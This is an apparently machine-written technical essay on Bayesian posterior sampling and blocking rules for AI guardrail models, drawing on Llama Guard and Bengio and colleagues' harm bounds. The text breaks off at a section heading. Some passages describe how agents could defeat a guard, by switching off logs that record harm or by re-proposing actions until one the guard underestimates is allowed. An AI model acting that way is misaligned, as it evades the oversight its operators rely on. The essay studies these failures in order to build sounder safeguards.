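# Amortized Posterior Sampling for Epistemic Uncertainty in Guardrail Models

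## Guardrail models and the uncertainty they leave out

A guardrail model checks another AI system's inputs, outputs, or planned actions, and can block them if the risk of harm looks too high. Most guardrail models in use today are language models. Developers run them alongside chatbots and AI agents because safety training does not make a model refuse every harmful request, and attackers keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusals.

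A guardrail model usually returns a verdict, often with a score between 0 and 1. The score doesn't show how firmly the model's data support it. Bayesian statistics addresses this by keeping many hypotheses that fit the data and checking whether they agree about the danger. Nobody can do this exactly for networks as large as today's. Amortized posterior sampling approximates it by training a network in advance to produce plausible hypotheses on demand with little computation.

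### From text to a probability

The usual design goes back to *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023), which fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to classify conversations. The guard's input has four parts: a list of harm categories with guidelines for each, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the AI's reply, the conversation, and the required output format. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the next. Its training data came from a set of 13,997 prompts and replies that Meta's in-house red team labelled, only part of which was used for training.

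Later guards take other inputs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes the content and any policy a developer writes as input, and reasons in text before giving its verdict. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026) checks the actions of agents that operate a computer. It receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the candidate action, and returns "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe" before the action runs. If the guard blocks the action, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes another one from the same state.

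A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, and the probability of harm has to be computed from these scores. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, which ignores all logits except those of the two label tokens and converts these two into probabilities that sum to one.

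$$p_{\text{unsafe}}=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

If the "unsafe" logit is 2.94 below the "safe" logit, the score is 0.05. The rescaling can hide how little probability the model puts on either label. A model that puts probability 0.002 on "safe", 0.001 on "unsafe" and the rest on unrelated words still gets a score of 0.33. *Granite Guardian* (2024) fixes a smaller problem of the same kind by summing the probabilities of the different spellings of "Yes" and "No" among the most likely tokens.

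Some guards provide no such number. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared models as content moderators but could record only a verdict and a self-reported confidence for GPT-5.4-mini, because its interface does not expose token probabilities. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves the score field empty for OpenAI's guard, explaining that the model gives a discrete verdict and no calibrated probability.

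*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that hides words of the text and measures how well it can restore them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Let $s$ be the log-likelihood under the unsafe assumption minus the log-likelihood under the safe one. If both labels are equally common, the probability that the text is unsafe is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If only one text in a hundred is unsafe, Bayes' rule requires subtracting about 4.6 from $s$ first, so a text that fits both labels equally well scores 0.01 instead of 0.5. The guard therefore has to model the whole text, but its answer still comes from one network with one setting of its weights.

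These scores also estimate how a labeller would judge a text. A harm probability is more demanding because it is the probability that a specified harmful event will follow, given the context and the proposed action.

### Two situations behind a score of 0.05

Suppose an agent asks to run a clean-up command on a company's server, and the guard estimates a 0.05 probability that the command destroys data. The command may have a known timing bug that corrupts the disk unpredictably in one run out of twenty, in which case every plausible hypothesis about the server gives 0.05. Or the command may be reliable, but it is unclear what is in the folder it would clean. Under nineteen of twenty equally plausible hypotheses, the folder holds temporary files. Under the other, it is a link to the company's only backups, which the command would certainly wipe. The average probability across these twenty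 hypotheses is also 0.05.

The timing bug creates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. The doubt about the folder is epistemic uncertainty, which shows up as disagreement among plausible hypotheses. More data or computation could remove it.

The difference matters in practice. Suppose twenty servers have the same set-up and each does one run. The timing bug has a 64% chance of causing data loss on at least one server. The doubtful folder has a 5% chance of causing all twenty to lose their backups and a 95% chance of causing no loss. The expected number of servers that lose data is one in both cases. Spending a few seconds checking where the folder points would settle the doubt about the backups, but it wouldn't reduce the risk from the bug.

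For a yes-or-no event the two kinds of uncertainty add up exactly. Write $p_h$ for the harm probability under hypothesis $h$ and $\bar p$ for the average over hypotheses. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\text{average of }p_h(1-p_h)+\text{variance of }p_h.$$

The left side is 0.0475 in both stories, but it comes entirely from the aleatoric term (the average) with the bug and entirely from the epistemic term (the variance) with the folder. Researchers often use mutual information in place of variance. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how Malinin and Gales applied mutual information and the level of disagreement to an ensemble of language models.

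*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of aleatoric uncertainty in a guard. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same opening of a reply can lead to a harmful or a harmless ending. This randomness would remain even with complete knowledge of the chatbot's weights. The researchers sampled 16 continuations of each opening, had a judge model assess each one, and trained the guard to predict the unsafe share. There is also some epistemic uncertainty, because 16 samples give only a rough estimate of the risk. If the true risk is 0.05, all 16 continuations are harmless 44% of the time, and more samples would narrow the estimate. If the judge model were wrong about what counts as harmful, that would add a further error, which the unsafe share would not reveal.

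The guard's token probabilities probably don't reveal the epistemic part of its uncertainty by themselves. *ToolSafe* (2026), on guards for tool-using agents, reports much lower entropy (less spread over possible next tokens) in guard models than in general-purpose language models. But Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a sharp distribution over tokens can coexist with real doubt about the question the action depends on. Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that the plausible hypotheses agree, especially since Liu and colleagues found existing guards overconfident.

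### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The Bayesian treatment starts from a set of hypotheses. A hypothesis can be an explanation of the data, such as a causal graph or a chain of written statements, or a predictor, meaning one setting of a neural network's weights. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard Bayesian definitions to a guardrail that rejects risky actions. Below, $h$ is a hypothesis, $D$ is the data, and $x$ is the context together with the proposed action.

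The prior $P(h)$ is the probability of a hypothesis $h$ before we see the data. In the folder example, we assign "temporary files" and "link to the backups" a prior of 0.5 each.

The likelihood is the probability of the data $D$ if the hypothesis $h$ is true. For independent observations $z_1,\dots,z_n$, it is the product $P(D\mid h)=\prod_i P(z_i\mid h)$. Suppose the guard sees a listing of file names that is nineteen times as probable if the folder holds temporary files as it would be otherwise.

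The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after the data, in proportion to prior times likelihood:

$$P(h\mid D)=\frac{P(h)\,P(D\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,P(D\mid h')}$$

Here it comes to 0.95 for temporary files and 0.05 for the link.

The posterior predictive averages the hypotheses' predictions with the posterior as weights:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,D)=\sum_h P(h\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,h)$$

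This gives $0.95\times 0+0.05\times 1=0.05$, the guard's score.

A mode is a separate region of high posterior probability. Its peak is a hypothesis $h^*$ with $P(h^*\mid D)\ge P(h\mid D)$ for every $h$ close to it. A posterior can have many modes, and ordinary training produces a single network near one of them. In the folder example, a guard that kept only the higher peak would assign harm a probability of exactly zero.

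A guard is calibrated if its scores match how often harm occurs. Formally, a guard with score $s(x)$ is calibrated if $P(\text{harm}\mid s(x)=p)=p$ for every $p$, so one in twenty of all actions with a score of 0.05 leads to harm. Liu and colleagues state the same condition for a guard's confidence in its own verdict.

Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper uses a committee to illustrate how the posterior predictive can mislead. The members' theories all fit the evidence equally well, and one unknown member is right. Averaging their forecasts gives each member an equal vote. If the correct member belongs to a small minority that foresees harm, the average will be reassuring. A cautious chair would also consider the most alarming forecast, discounted by how plausible the theory behind it is, and rules for blocking can build on that idea.

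*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) argues more generally that Bayesian inference hides a system's epistemic uncertainty, because averaging over models collapses diverse possibilities into one estimate. This criticism is fair for a guard that reports only the average, but weaker for one that keeps the individual hypotheses, because their disagreement can still be inspected. The samples are therefore more useful to a guard than their average.

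### Why the posterior is out of reach, and what amortization trades

The posterior is hard to compute because the sum in its denominator runs over every hypothesis. For a network with eight billion weights, even if each weight could take only two values, the sum would have $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ terms. Papamarkou and colleagues call a full posterior over a language model's parameters "out of reach in realistic systems", and cite arguments that it may be a poor way to represent epistemic uncertainty in such large models. They prefer to put the Bayesian reasoning in the software that directs the models. Explanations written as graphs or sentences are smaller than weight settings, but the number of possible explanations also grows very quickly with length.

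The classical way to avoid computing the sum is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The algorithm starts from some hypothesis, proposes small random changes, and accepts or rejects each one so that in the long run it visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. It uses only ratios of probabilities, so the sum in the denominator cancels. But the chain may have to run for a long time, and it can get stuck in one mode when reaching another requires passing through very improbable hypotheses.

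Amortization moves this work into training. A network learns once to produce approximate posterior samples, and each new case then costs only a quick run of the network. If training costs $C$, a chain costs $m$ per query and the trained sampler costs $a$, amortization pays off after

$$N>\frac{C}{m-a}$$

queries. With invented but not absurd figures (1,000 hours of training, ten minutes per chain, a tenth of a second per run of the network) the break-even point is about 6,000 queries. A guard on a busy service would pass that very quickly. Delay may weigh even more than total cost, since few users would wait ten minutes for permission to run each command. Checking is already expensive: OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches, and it uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content the slower model reviews.

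Running an MCMC chain longer on a hard case brings it closer to the posterior. Amortized sampling loses this advantage because a trained sampler repeats its errors however many samples one draws, unless a further step reweights them. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) add in *GFlowNet Foundations* that training the sampler would be as intractable as MCMC if the modes had no structure from which the network could predict where new ones lie. This is a concern for guardrails, since a rare route to disaster may resemble nothing the sampler encountered in its training.

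LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, plans to use such a posterior as a guardrail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that approximates the posterior over statements in natural language. An amortized component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that bear on a query, and the predictor assesses them and averages over them. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents the system as a way to block harmful actions by other AIs. The paper's formal argument concerns the danger that the predictor develops goals of its own. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computation, which are the errors that a guard with a poor approximation to the posterior would make.

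### Four methods and two tests

Four families of methods are the main candidates for the approximation. They differ in what they sample.

- A GFlowNet (generative flow network) samples explanations, building each one step by step, for instance edge by edge in a causal graph, with a probability proportional to a reward that the designer sets to prior times likelihood.
- Amortized variational inference trains a network to output a distribution of a convenient form, often a Gaussian, and samples unobserved causes or network weights from it.
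- A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points, and each finished network serves as one sampled predictor.
- A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one trained network, using the curvature of the loss there, and samples predictors from that neighbourhood.

Only GFlowNets and amortized variational inference are amortized in the strict sense, meaning that they train a network to sample. Ensembles and Laplace approximations also do most of their computation before deployment, and they are the natural alternatives. Papamarkou and colleagues trace variational and Laplace methods for neural networks to the late 1980s and early 1990s.

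Whichever method a guard uses, it must not miss a plausible dangerous hypothesis. Even a perfect sampler can miss one by chance. If the hypothesis has posterior probability 0.05, 20 draws will miss it more than a third of the time, and it takes 59 draws to bring that chance below 5%. A sampler that never reaches the hypothesis's mode will miss it no matter how many draws it makes.

The guard's probabilities must also match observed frequencies. A guard can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose one action in ten thousand resembles the clean-up command, and the guard gives those actions a harm probability of 0 where the posterior gives 0.05. Averaged over all actions, the error is 0.000005, too small for any realistic calibration test to detect. A guard could also sample the exact posterior and still be badly calibrated because its prior was wrong. If links to backups are far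 more common on real servers than the prior implies, commands with a score of 0.05 will destroy data much more often than one time in twenty.

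## Decide how uncertainty will block an action

To decide which actions to block, the developer needs a rule as well as a posterior. The rule turns many hypotheses, each with a posterior probability and a harm probability, into one decision. Reasonable rules can give different decisions for the same action. They also tolerate different sampling errors, so it makes sense to choose the rule before the sampler. Bengio and colleagues analyse several candidate rules in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, the 2024 paper that introduced the committee with one correct member.

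A larger version of the clean-up command can serve as a test case. The guard starts with four explanations of what the folder contains, each with a prior probability of 0.25. It then reads the file listing and updates their probabilities. It blocks the command if the resulting probability of harm exceeds 0.05.

| Explanation | Posterior | Harm probability | Posterior × harm | Posterior ÷ running total |
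|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: temporary files | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 1.00 |
| B: cached downloads | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.29 |
| C: old logs | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| D: a link to the backups | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

The running total in the last column adds up the posteriors from the top row down to the current one.

### The average and the most alarming candidate

The posterior predictive rule compares the average harm probability with the threshold. Here the average is 0.060, the sum of the fourth column, so the guard blocks the action. Explanation D accounts for three quarters of that average.

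Averaging is well justified because, if the posterior is right, no other rule has a lower expected loss. If blocking a harmless command incurs a loss of $b$ and the harm incurs a loss of $L$, allowing the command has the lower expected loss whenever its harm probability is below $b/L$. A threshold of 0.05 therefore suits an operator who considers lost data twenty times as bad as a blocked command. But averaging can override a correct minority, as in the committee. If D were true but had a posterior of 0.03 instead of 0.05, the average would drop to about 0.042 and the command would run.

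Bengio and colleagues therefore look for an upper bound on the harm probability under the true hypothesis, which nobody knows. Write $P_t(h)$ for the posterior of hypothesis $h$ after $t$ observations, $P_0(h)$ for its prior and $p_h$ for its harm probability. Their Proposition 3.3 uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm:

$$\tilde h=\arg\max_h P_t(h)\,p_h$$

The guard then compares $p_{\tilde h}$ with the threshold. D has the largest product in the table, so the guard uses 0.90 and blocks the action.

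The proof takes one line. Suppose the true hypothesis $h^*$ already has the highest posterior. Then

$$P_t(h^*)\,p_{\tilde h}\;\ge\;P_t(\tilde h)\,p_{\tilde h}\;\ge\;P_t(h^*)\,p_{h^*}.$$

The first step holds because $h^*$ has the highest posterior, and the second because $\tilde h$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P_t(h^*)$ gives $p_{\tilde h}\ge p_{h^*}$, so the guard's figure is at least as high as the true risk.

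The supposition eventually holds if the data are i.i.d. (independent draws from one unchanging distribution), the true hypothesis has a positive prior, the hypotheses form a countable set, and no two of them predict the same distribution of observations. Under these conditions, the posterior of the true hypothesis tends to 1, so it remains the highest from some number of observations $N$ onwards, though the theorem does not give a value for $N$.

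How long it takes to tell the true hypothesis from a rival depends on how much their predictions differ. With each observation, the logarithm of the ratio of their posterior probabilities grows on average by the relative entropy between their predictions. If a coin is fair, about six flips are typically enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the hypothesis that it lands heads 90% of the time, but reaching the same odds against a hypothesis of 51% heads takes about 15,000. Two hypotheses about a server that differ only in their predictions about a rare disaster may be even harder to tell apart.

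The rule can fail before $N$. If D's posterior were 0.005, explanation A would have the largest product, and the guard would allow the command based on A's risk of 0.01, even if D were true. After $N$, the rule is safe but can be very pessimistic. If A is true, as its lead suggests, the guard's risk estimate of 0.90 is ninety times the real risk.

### A bound that survives changing data

An agent's data are rarely i.i.d., because its own actions change what it sees next. For this case Bengio and colleagues track the inverse of the truth's posterior, $W_t=1/P_t(h^*)$. Let $q(z)$ be the probability of the next observation $z$ under the true hypothesis, and $m(z)$ its posterior-weighted average over all hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives

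$$W_{t+1}=W_t\,\frac{m(z)}{q(z)}.$$

The expected value of $W_{t+1}$ weights each possible $z$ by its true probability $q(z)$. The two $q(z)$ terms cancel, leaving $W_t$ times a sum of $m(z)$ that is at most 1. So $W_t$ never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

Suppose a coin is fair, and the only other hypothesis is that it lands heads 90% of the time. With equal priors, $W_0=2$. One head raises $W$ to 2.8 and one tail lowers it to 1.2. These outcomes are equally likely, so $W$ stays at 2 on average, even though an unlucky run of heads can make the true hypothesis look less probable.

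By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at $W_0$ has a probability of at most $W_0/\lambda$ of ever reaching $\lambda$. Bengio and colleagues compare $W_t$ to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a share had more than a one-in-ten chance of rising tenfold, buying it and selling after a tenfold rise would be profitable on average. Setting $\lambda=W_0/\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the truth never falls below $\delta P_0(h^*)$, however long the guard runs. For the folder, with a prior of 0.25 and $\delta=0.16$, this floor is 0.04.

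The floor is nearly the best possible. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and assigns the first observation a probability of 16%, while its only rival assigns it 100%. If both assign the same probabilities to all later observations, the true hypothesis has a 16% chance of its posterior dropping to about 0.0016 at the first step and staying there forever.

Two bounds follow from the floor. The weak bound (Proposition 4.3) divides the largest product by it:

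$$p_{h^*}\le\frac{\max_h P_t(h)\,p_h}{\delta P_0(h^*)}$$

For the folder, this is 0.045/0.04, or 1.125. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information. Even at $\delta=1$, where the guarantee has zero confidence, the bound is 0.18, so no choice of $\delta$ can bring it down to the 0.05 threshold for clearing this command.

Proposition 4.5 is stronger. The guard ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total of posteriors, including its own. These hypotheses form the credible set, and the guard uses the highest harm probability in it. Because the running total never exceeds 1, any hypothesis with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ is included. So if $\alpha<\delta P_0(h^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true hypothesis $h^*$ stays in the set at all times, and the set's highest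 harm probability is at least as high as the true risk.

The last column of the table shows which hypotheses are in the set. At $\alpha=0.10$ the set contains A, B and C, the maximum is 0.04, and the guard allows the command. At $\alpha=0.04$ it also contains D, the maximum is 0.90, and the guard blocks the command. The guarantee is weaker at $\alpha=0.10$. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.25, $\delta$ must be above 0.40, so confidence is below 60%, compared with about 84% at $\alpha=0.04$. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0125 with that prior, or below 0.00005 with a uniform prior over a thousand hypotheses. If the prior isn't uniform, the designer has to guess how low the true hypothesis's prior might be.

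### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues compared the rules in a simulated bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picked one of ten "arms" with unknown rewards. Each arm had ten on-or-off features that the agent could see. A hidden ten-bit vector determined which features counted towards the reward. Each arm's reward followed a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the number of these features that the arm had. The agent started with a uniform prior over the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible vectors and updated it exactly after every reward.

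The bandit exploded, ending the episode, if a reward exceeded a limit set at roughly the average payoff of the best arm. The most profitable actions were therefore also the most dangerous. The agent took at most 25 steps, choosing partly at random but favouring arms with high expected reward. A guardrail removed any arm whose estimated chance of explosion was above a threshold, and the episode also ended if no arm was left. The researchers tried the posterior predictive rule, the largest-product rule, the credible-set rule at several values of $\alpha$, and a "cheating" rule that knew the true vector. They ran 10,000 episodes and varied the threshold.

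The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths at low thresholds but many at a threshold of 0.1, even though its risk estimates were perfect. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. The posterior predictive guardrail had no deaths at low thresholds, but at higher ones the agent died often and generally earned less than it did with the cheating guardrail.

With $\alpha$ near 0, the credible-set guardrail rejected almost every action, so deaths and rewards were both low. This happened even at high thresholds, because the maximum over so many vectors usually overstated the risk. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected very little and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward, but at a threshold of 0.1 early deaths began to reduce the gains. For intermediate values of $\alpha$, the results were sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than those of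 the posterior predictive rule. The largest-product rule was about as cautious as the credible-set rule with a low $\alpha$, even though the experiment violated the largest-product rule's assumption of i.i.d. data.

A second test measured how often the credible-set maximum was at least as high as the true risk, using another 10,000 episodes in which the agent picked arms uniformly and nothing ended the episode early. With 1,024 equally likely vectors, the theorem guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.001. At larger values of $\alpha$, the maximum still covered the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. A guard with a good overall coverage rate can therefore still fail on the actions that are most important to catch.

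I would not read the experiment as a defeat for the cautious rules.

The vectors came from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the posterior predictive was calibrated by construction. This is the best case for averaging, but caution matters most when the prior is wrong. The experiment also tested only the rules, not an approximate sampler. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes the simulations as toy settings that allow exact Bayesian calculations.

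### Comparing an action with doing nothing

For LawZero's planned predictor, Bengio and colleagues proposed a different rule in 2026. The guard estimates the probability of harm twice, once if the system releases an answer and once if it abstains. It then takes the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{1-p_{\text{abstain}}}$$

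If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\kappa$, the system withholds the answer, and the same test can apply to an action. Suppose the clean-up command has a harm probability of 0.060, and there is a 0.01 chance of losing the data even if the command never runs. Then $\Delta$ is 1.84, so running the command multiplies the odds of harm by 6.3. A guard with $\kappa=1.5$ would block the command.

Subtracting the background risk keeps the guard from blocking actions because of harms they don't affect. But the rule limits relative increases in risk, so with $\kappa=1.5$ it blocks an action that raises the risk from one in a million to five in a million ($\Delta=1.61$) and allows one that raises it from 50% to 80% ($\Delta=1.39$). A relative limit suits rare catastrophes, the 2026 paper's main concern. For harms that are already likely, a developer would probably also want to limit the absolute probability.

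The rule also assumes that abstaining is the conservative choice. That is reasonable for a question-answering system, but an agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage by stopping. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis and that an agent needs a conservative default action.

Even a sound limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If each action has a 5% chance of causing harm, 25 independent actions have a 72% chance of causing at least one harm. Keeping the total at 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per action. If ten releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.5 and the effects added up, the odds of harm would be 148 times as high. The 2026 paper sets a second threshold for the whole deployment but leaves open how to derive one threshold from the other. It mentions a risk budget as one option, with each action using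 up part of the total.

The predictor's probability approximates a posterior predictive, so this is still an averaging rule. To allow for approximation error, Bengio and colleagues add a safety margin. If the estimate could be off by 0.02, a guard with a limit of 0.05 should release only answers that score below 0.03. This works if developers know how large the error can be on the queries that matter, which is hard to establish when those queries are rare.

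### Too cautious to be useful

Adding hypotheses can raise the maximum but never lower it. A broad prior will include simple hypotheses under which everything has been harmless so far but the next clean-up command destroys the server. No amount of past data counts against these hypotheses, because they fit it as well as the others do. If $\alpha$ is low enough to admit one of them, the guard blocks every clean-up command.

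Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They suggest a mentor that demonstrates harmless behaviour to the agent, an idea from earlier work by Cohen and Hutter. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) develop this idea for a reward-maximizing agent. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward as low as $-L$. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and a lot to lose. A trusted mentor, who can be a human or another AI policy, takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to $-1$ or below.

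This works much like a blocking threshold. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its expected value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. The mentor therefore takes over whenever $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 0.05 for $L=39$. A higher $L$ makes the agent more cautious.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this caution has a limited cost. The expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most

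$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor and $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment. With $L=39$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $w=2^{-100}$, that is about 270,000 steps over the agent's whole life. The agent also hands control to mentors at random times, less and less often, to learn from them. In the long run it does about as well as its best mentor or better on almost all steps.

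The safety theorem covers any event that a short computer program can recognize. If $L$ is large enough, the agent's own policy will cause such an event only after a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit in the program doubles both the required $L$ and the bound on deferrals. The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so it also rules out simple achievements that no mentor has managed. The exact agent is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested an approximation. Their result shows how caution trades off against usefulness, but it doesn't provide a setting that a developer could use today.

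### When the truth is missing from the prior

All the bounds in the 2024 paper require the true hypothesis to have a positive prior. According to the critique *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, the guarantee has no approximate version to fall back on if that prior is zero. Checking that the prior is positive would require verifying that the guard's model of the world is adequate, which is the original safety problem.

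Bengio and colleagues give an example of how badly inference can fail. Suppose the guard has only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 90% of the time or that it lands heads 10% of the time, but the real coin is fair. Three more heads than tails give odds of 729 to 1 for the first hypothesis, and three more tails than heads give the same odds for the second. The posterior will swing forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

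The critique is right about the theorem as stated, but the proof still gives a weaker guarantee when the truth is missing from the set. Suppose the set contains a stand-in that gives the data so far at least $c$ times the probability that the truth gives them. The supermartingale argument then keeps the stand-in's posterior at or above $c\delta$ times its prior. If the stand-in's harm probability is at least the true one, a credible set with $\alpha$ below that bound still covers the risk. However, $c$ usually shrinks as data accumulate, so the protection gradually weakens. For example, when a coin with 51% heads stands in for a fair one, $c$ typically falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 5,000 flips.

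The safety half of Ebtekar and Cohen's result does not require the condition. Its proof relies on a prior broad enough to cover every computable environment, and it does not use the prior weight of the true environment. A prior this broad makes the agent incomputable.

Developers can also set a threshold without relying on any hypotheses. *CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phones, which uses a method called conformal risk control. The developer collects $n$ past actions, each with a risk score and a label for whether it was harmful, and chooses the highest threshold at which

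$$\frac{(\text{harmful actions the guard would have allowed})+1}{n+1}\le a.$$

With 999 labelled actions and a budget $a$ of 0.01, the threshold may let through up to nine harmful actions. If future actions are exchangeable with the labelled ones (roughly, if they come from the same mix), then on average at most 1% of proposed actions will be both harmful and allowed. This holds however poor the scores are. The harmful share of allowed actions can be higher. If the guard blocks half of all proposals, that share can reach 2%.

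Conformal control avoids an assumption about the prior but assumes that future actions will resemble the calibration data. An attacker who looks for new weaknesses will violate that assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a rare kind of action could be harmful every time without pushing the average over the limit. Conformal control therefore complements a search for dangerous hypotheses but can't replace one.

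### When the records are wrong

A guard learns about harm from records, which can fail. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that differ only in how they define harm: the first defines it as what actually happens, and the second as whatever the log shows. As long as the log works, both predict the same data, so no evidence can separate them and their relative weight stays the same as in the prior. If the log misses a harm, the data favour the second hypothesis, which is wrong.

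The proposed response is to block the first act of tampering. Suppose an agent asks to switch off the server's log. This is harmful under the first hypothesis but not under the second, because the log records nothing when it is off. If the first has a posterior of 0.01 and the second 0.99, the average harm probability is only 0.01 and the guard allows the action. A credible set with $\alpha=0.005$ contains both hypotheses, so the maximum harm probability is 1 and the guard blocks the action. This is probably the best argument for using the maximum instead of the average. It depends on tampering being harmful under the correct hypothesis, and on the log having worked until then. After one successful act of tampering, the correct hypothesis may lose so much weight that it drops out of the set.

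### What each rule needs from a sampler

An averaging rule requires hypotheses sampled in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If a sampler's distribution differs from the posterior by a total variation distance of $\epsilon$ (half the sum of the absolute differences), the average harm probability is off by at most $\epsilon$. The folder's average is 0.01 above the threshold, so an error of that size could change the verdict. Random sampling adds further error, and even a perfect sampler needs about 1,500 independent draws to reduce the standard error to 0.005, half the margin.

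To take the maximum over a credible set, a guard needs to find each dangerous hypothesis only once. If it can compute prior times likelihood for every hypothesis it finds, it can rank them directly instead of counting how often each one turns up, because the comparison with the running total, like MCMC, uses only ratios. The effect of missing a hypothesis then depends on which one it is. Missing explanation A would raise D's share of the running total from 0.05 to 0.125 and bring D into the set at $\alpha=0.10$, making the guard more cautious, while missing D would remove the only warning.

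Covering the credible set with a strong guarantee can require many posterior samples. With 1,024 hypotheses that are equally likely under the prior and 95% confidence, the set can include a hypothesis with a posterior probability of about 0.00005. Drawing that hypothesis at least once with 95% probability would take about 61,000 samples from the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

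With the largest-product rule, the guard can take a shortcut and sample hypotheses in proportion to posterior times harm. In the folder example, this would produce D in three draws out of four instead of one in twenty. Squaring the products first, which is equivalent to sampling at a lower temperature, raises D's share to 96%. Bengio and colleagues suggest low-temperature sampling with amortized inference for this search. The sampler still has to learn where the hypotheses with large products are, and a guard that uses this rule has only the rule's weaker guarantee.

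If the agent keeps proposing actions until one is allowed, it will tend to find those whose risk the guard underestimates, even if the guard's errors are small on average. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for an agent that has learned to exploit these errors.

The size of the hypothesis space also limits which blocking rules are practical. With a uniform prior over the weight settings of a large network, $\alpha$ would have to be so small that the credible set would contain too many predictors to examine. A guard can still average over sampled predictors, but a useful worst-case guarantee needs far fewer hypotheses or a prior concentrated on a few of them.

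## Choose what the posterior is over

The developer of a guard has to decide what the posterior ranges over before picking a sampling method. The main options are neural network weights, the functions such networks compute, and explicit explanations of the data. This choice determines what counts as one hypothesis and what the hypotheses can disagree about.

### Many weight settings, one function

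In a network with two hidden units that feed a single output, swapping the units along with their incoming and outgoing weights changes the list of weights but not the output for any input. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ such orderings, or more than $10^{13{,}000}$ for 4,096 units. Many networks also use the ReLU activation, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. In these networks, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged.

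Different weight settings that compute the same function make identical predictions, so averaging over weights gives the same posterior predictive as averaging over functions.

Duplicate hypotheses can change the decision when a rule ranks hypotheses individually. Suppose each of the four explanations in the folder example appears twice, with half of its posterior on each copy. The guard's beliefs about the folder are unchanged, the average harm probability is still 0.060, and an averaging guard still blocks the command. But each copy of the link explanation now has a posterior of only 0.025, about 2.6% of the running total. A credible set with $\alpha=0.04$ leaves both copies out, so the highest remaining harm probability is 0.04 and the guard allows the command.

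A posterior over functions merges the copies:

$$P(f\mid D)=\sum_{w:\,f_w=f}P(w\mid D),$$

with an integral in place of the sum if the weights are continuous. Developers can then state the prior in terms of outputs, for example that the harm probability should return to some base rate for unfamiliar actions. The difficulty is that nobody can compare two large networks on every possible text. In practice developers compare them on a finite set of inputs, and the result depends on which inputs they picked.

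Explanations can have duplicates too. In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues note that different programs can implement the same causal model. Some distinct models also can't be told apart, such as one where mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds and one where mass in pounds determines mass in kilograms. A guard that ranks written explanations would have to merge the equivalent ones first.

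### Explanations that agree about the past

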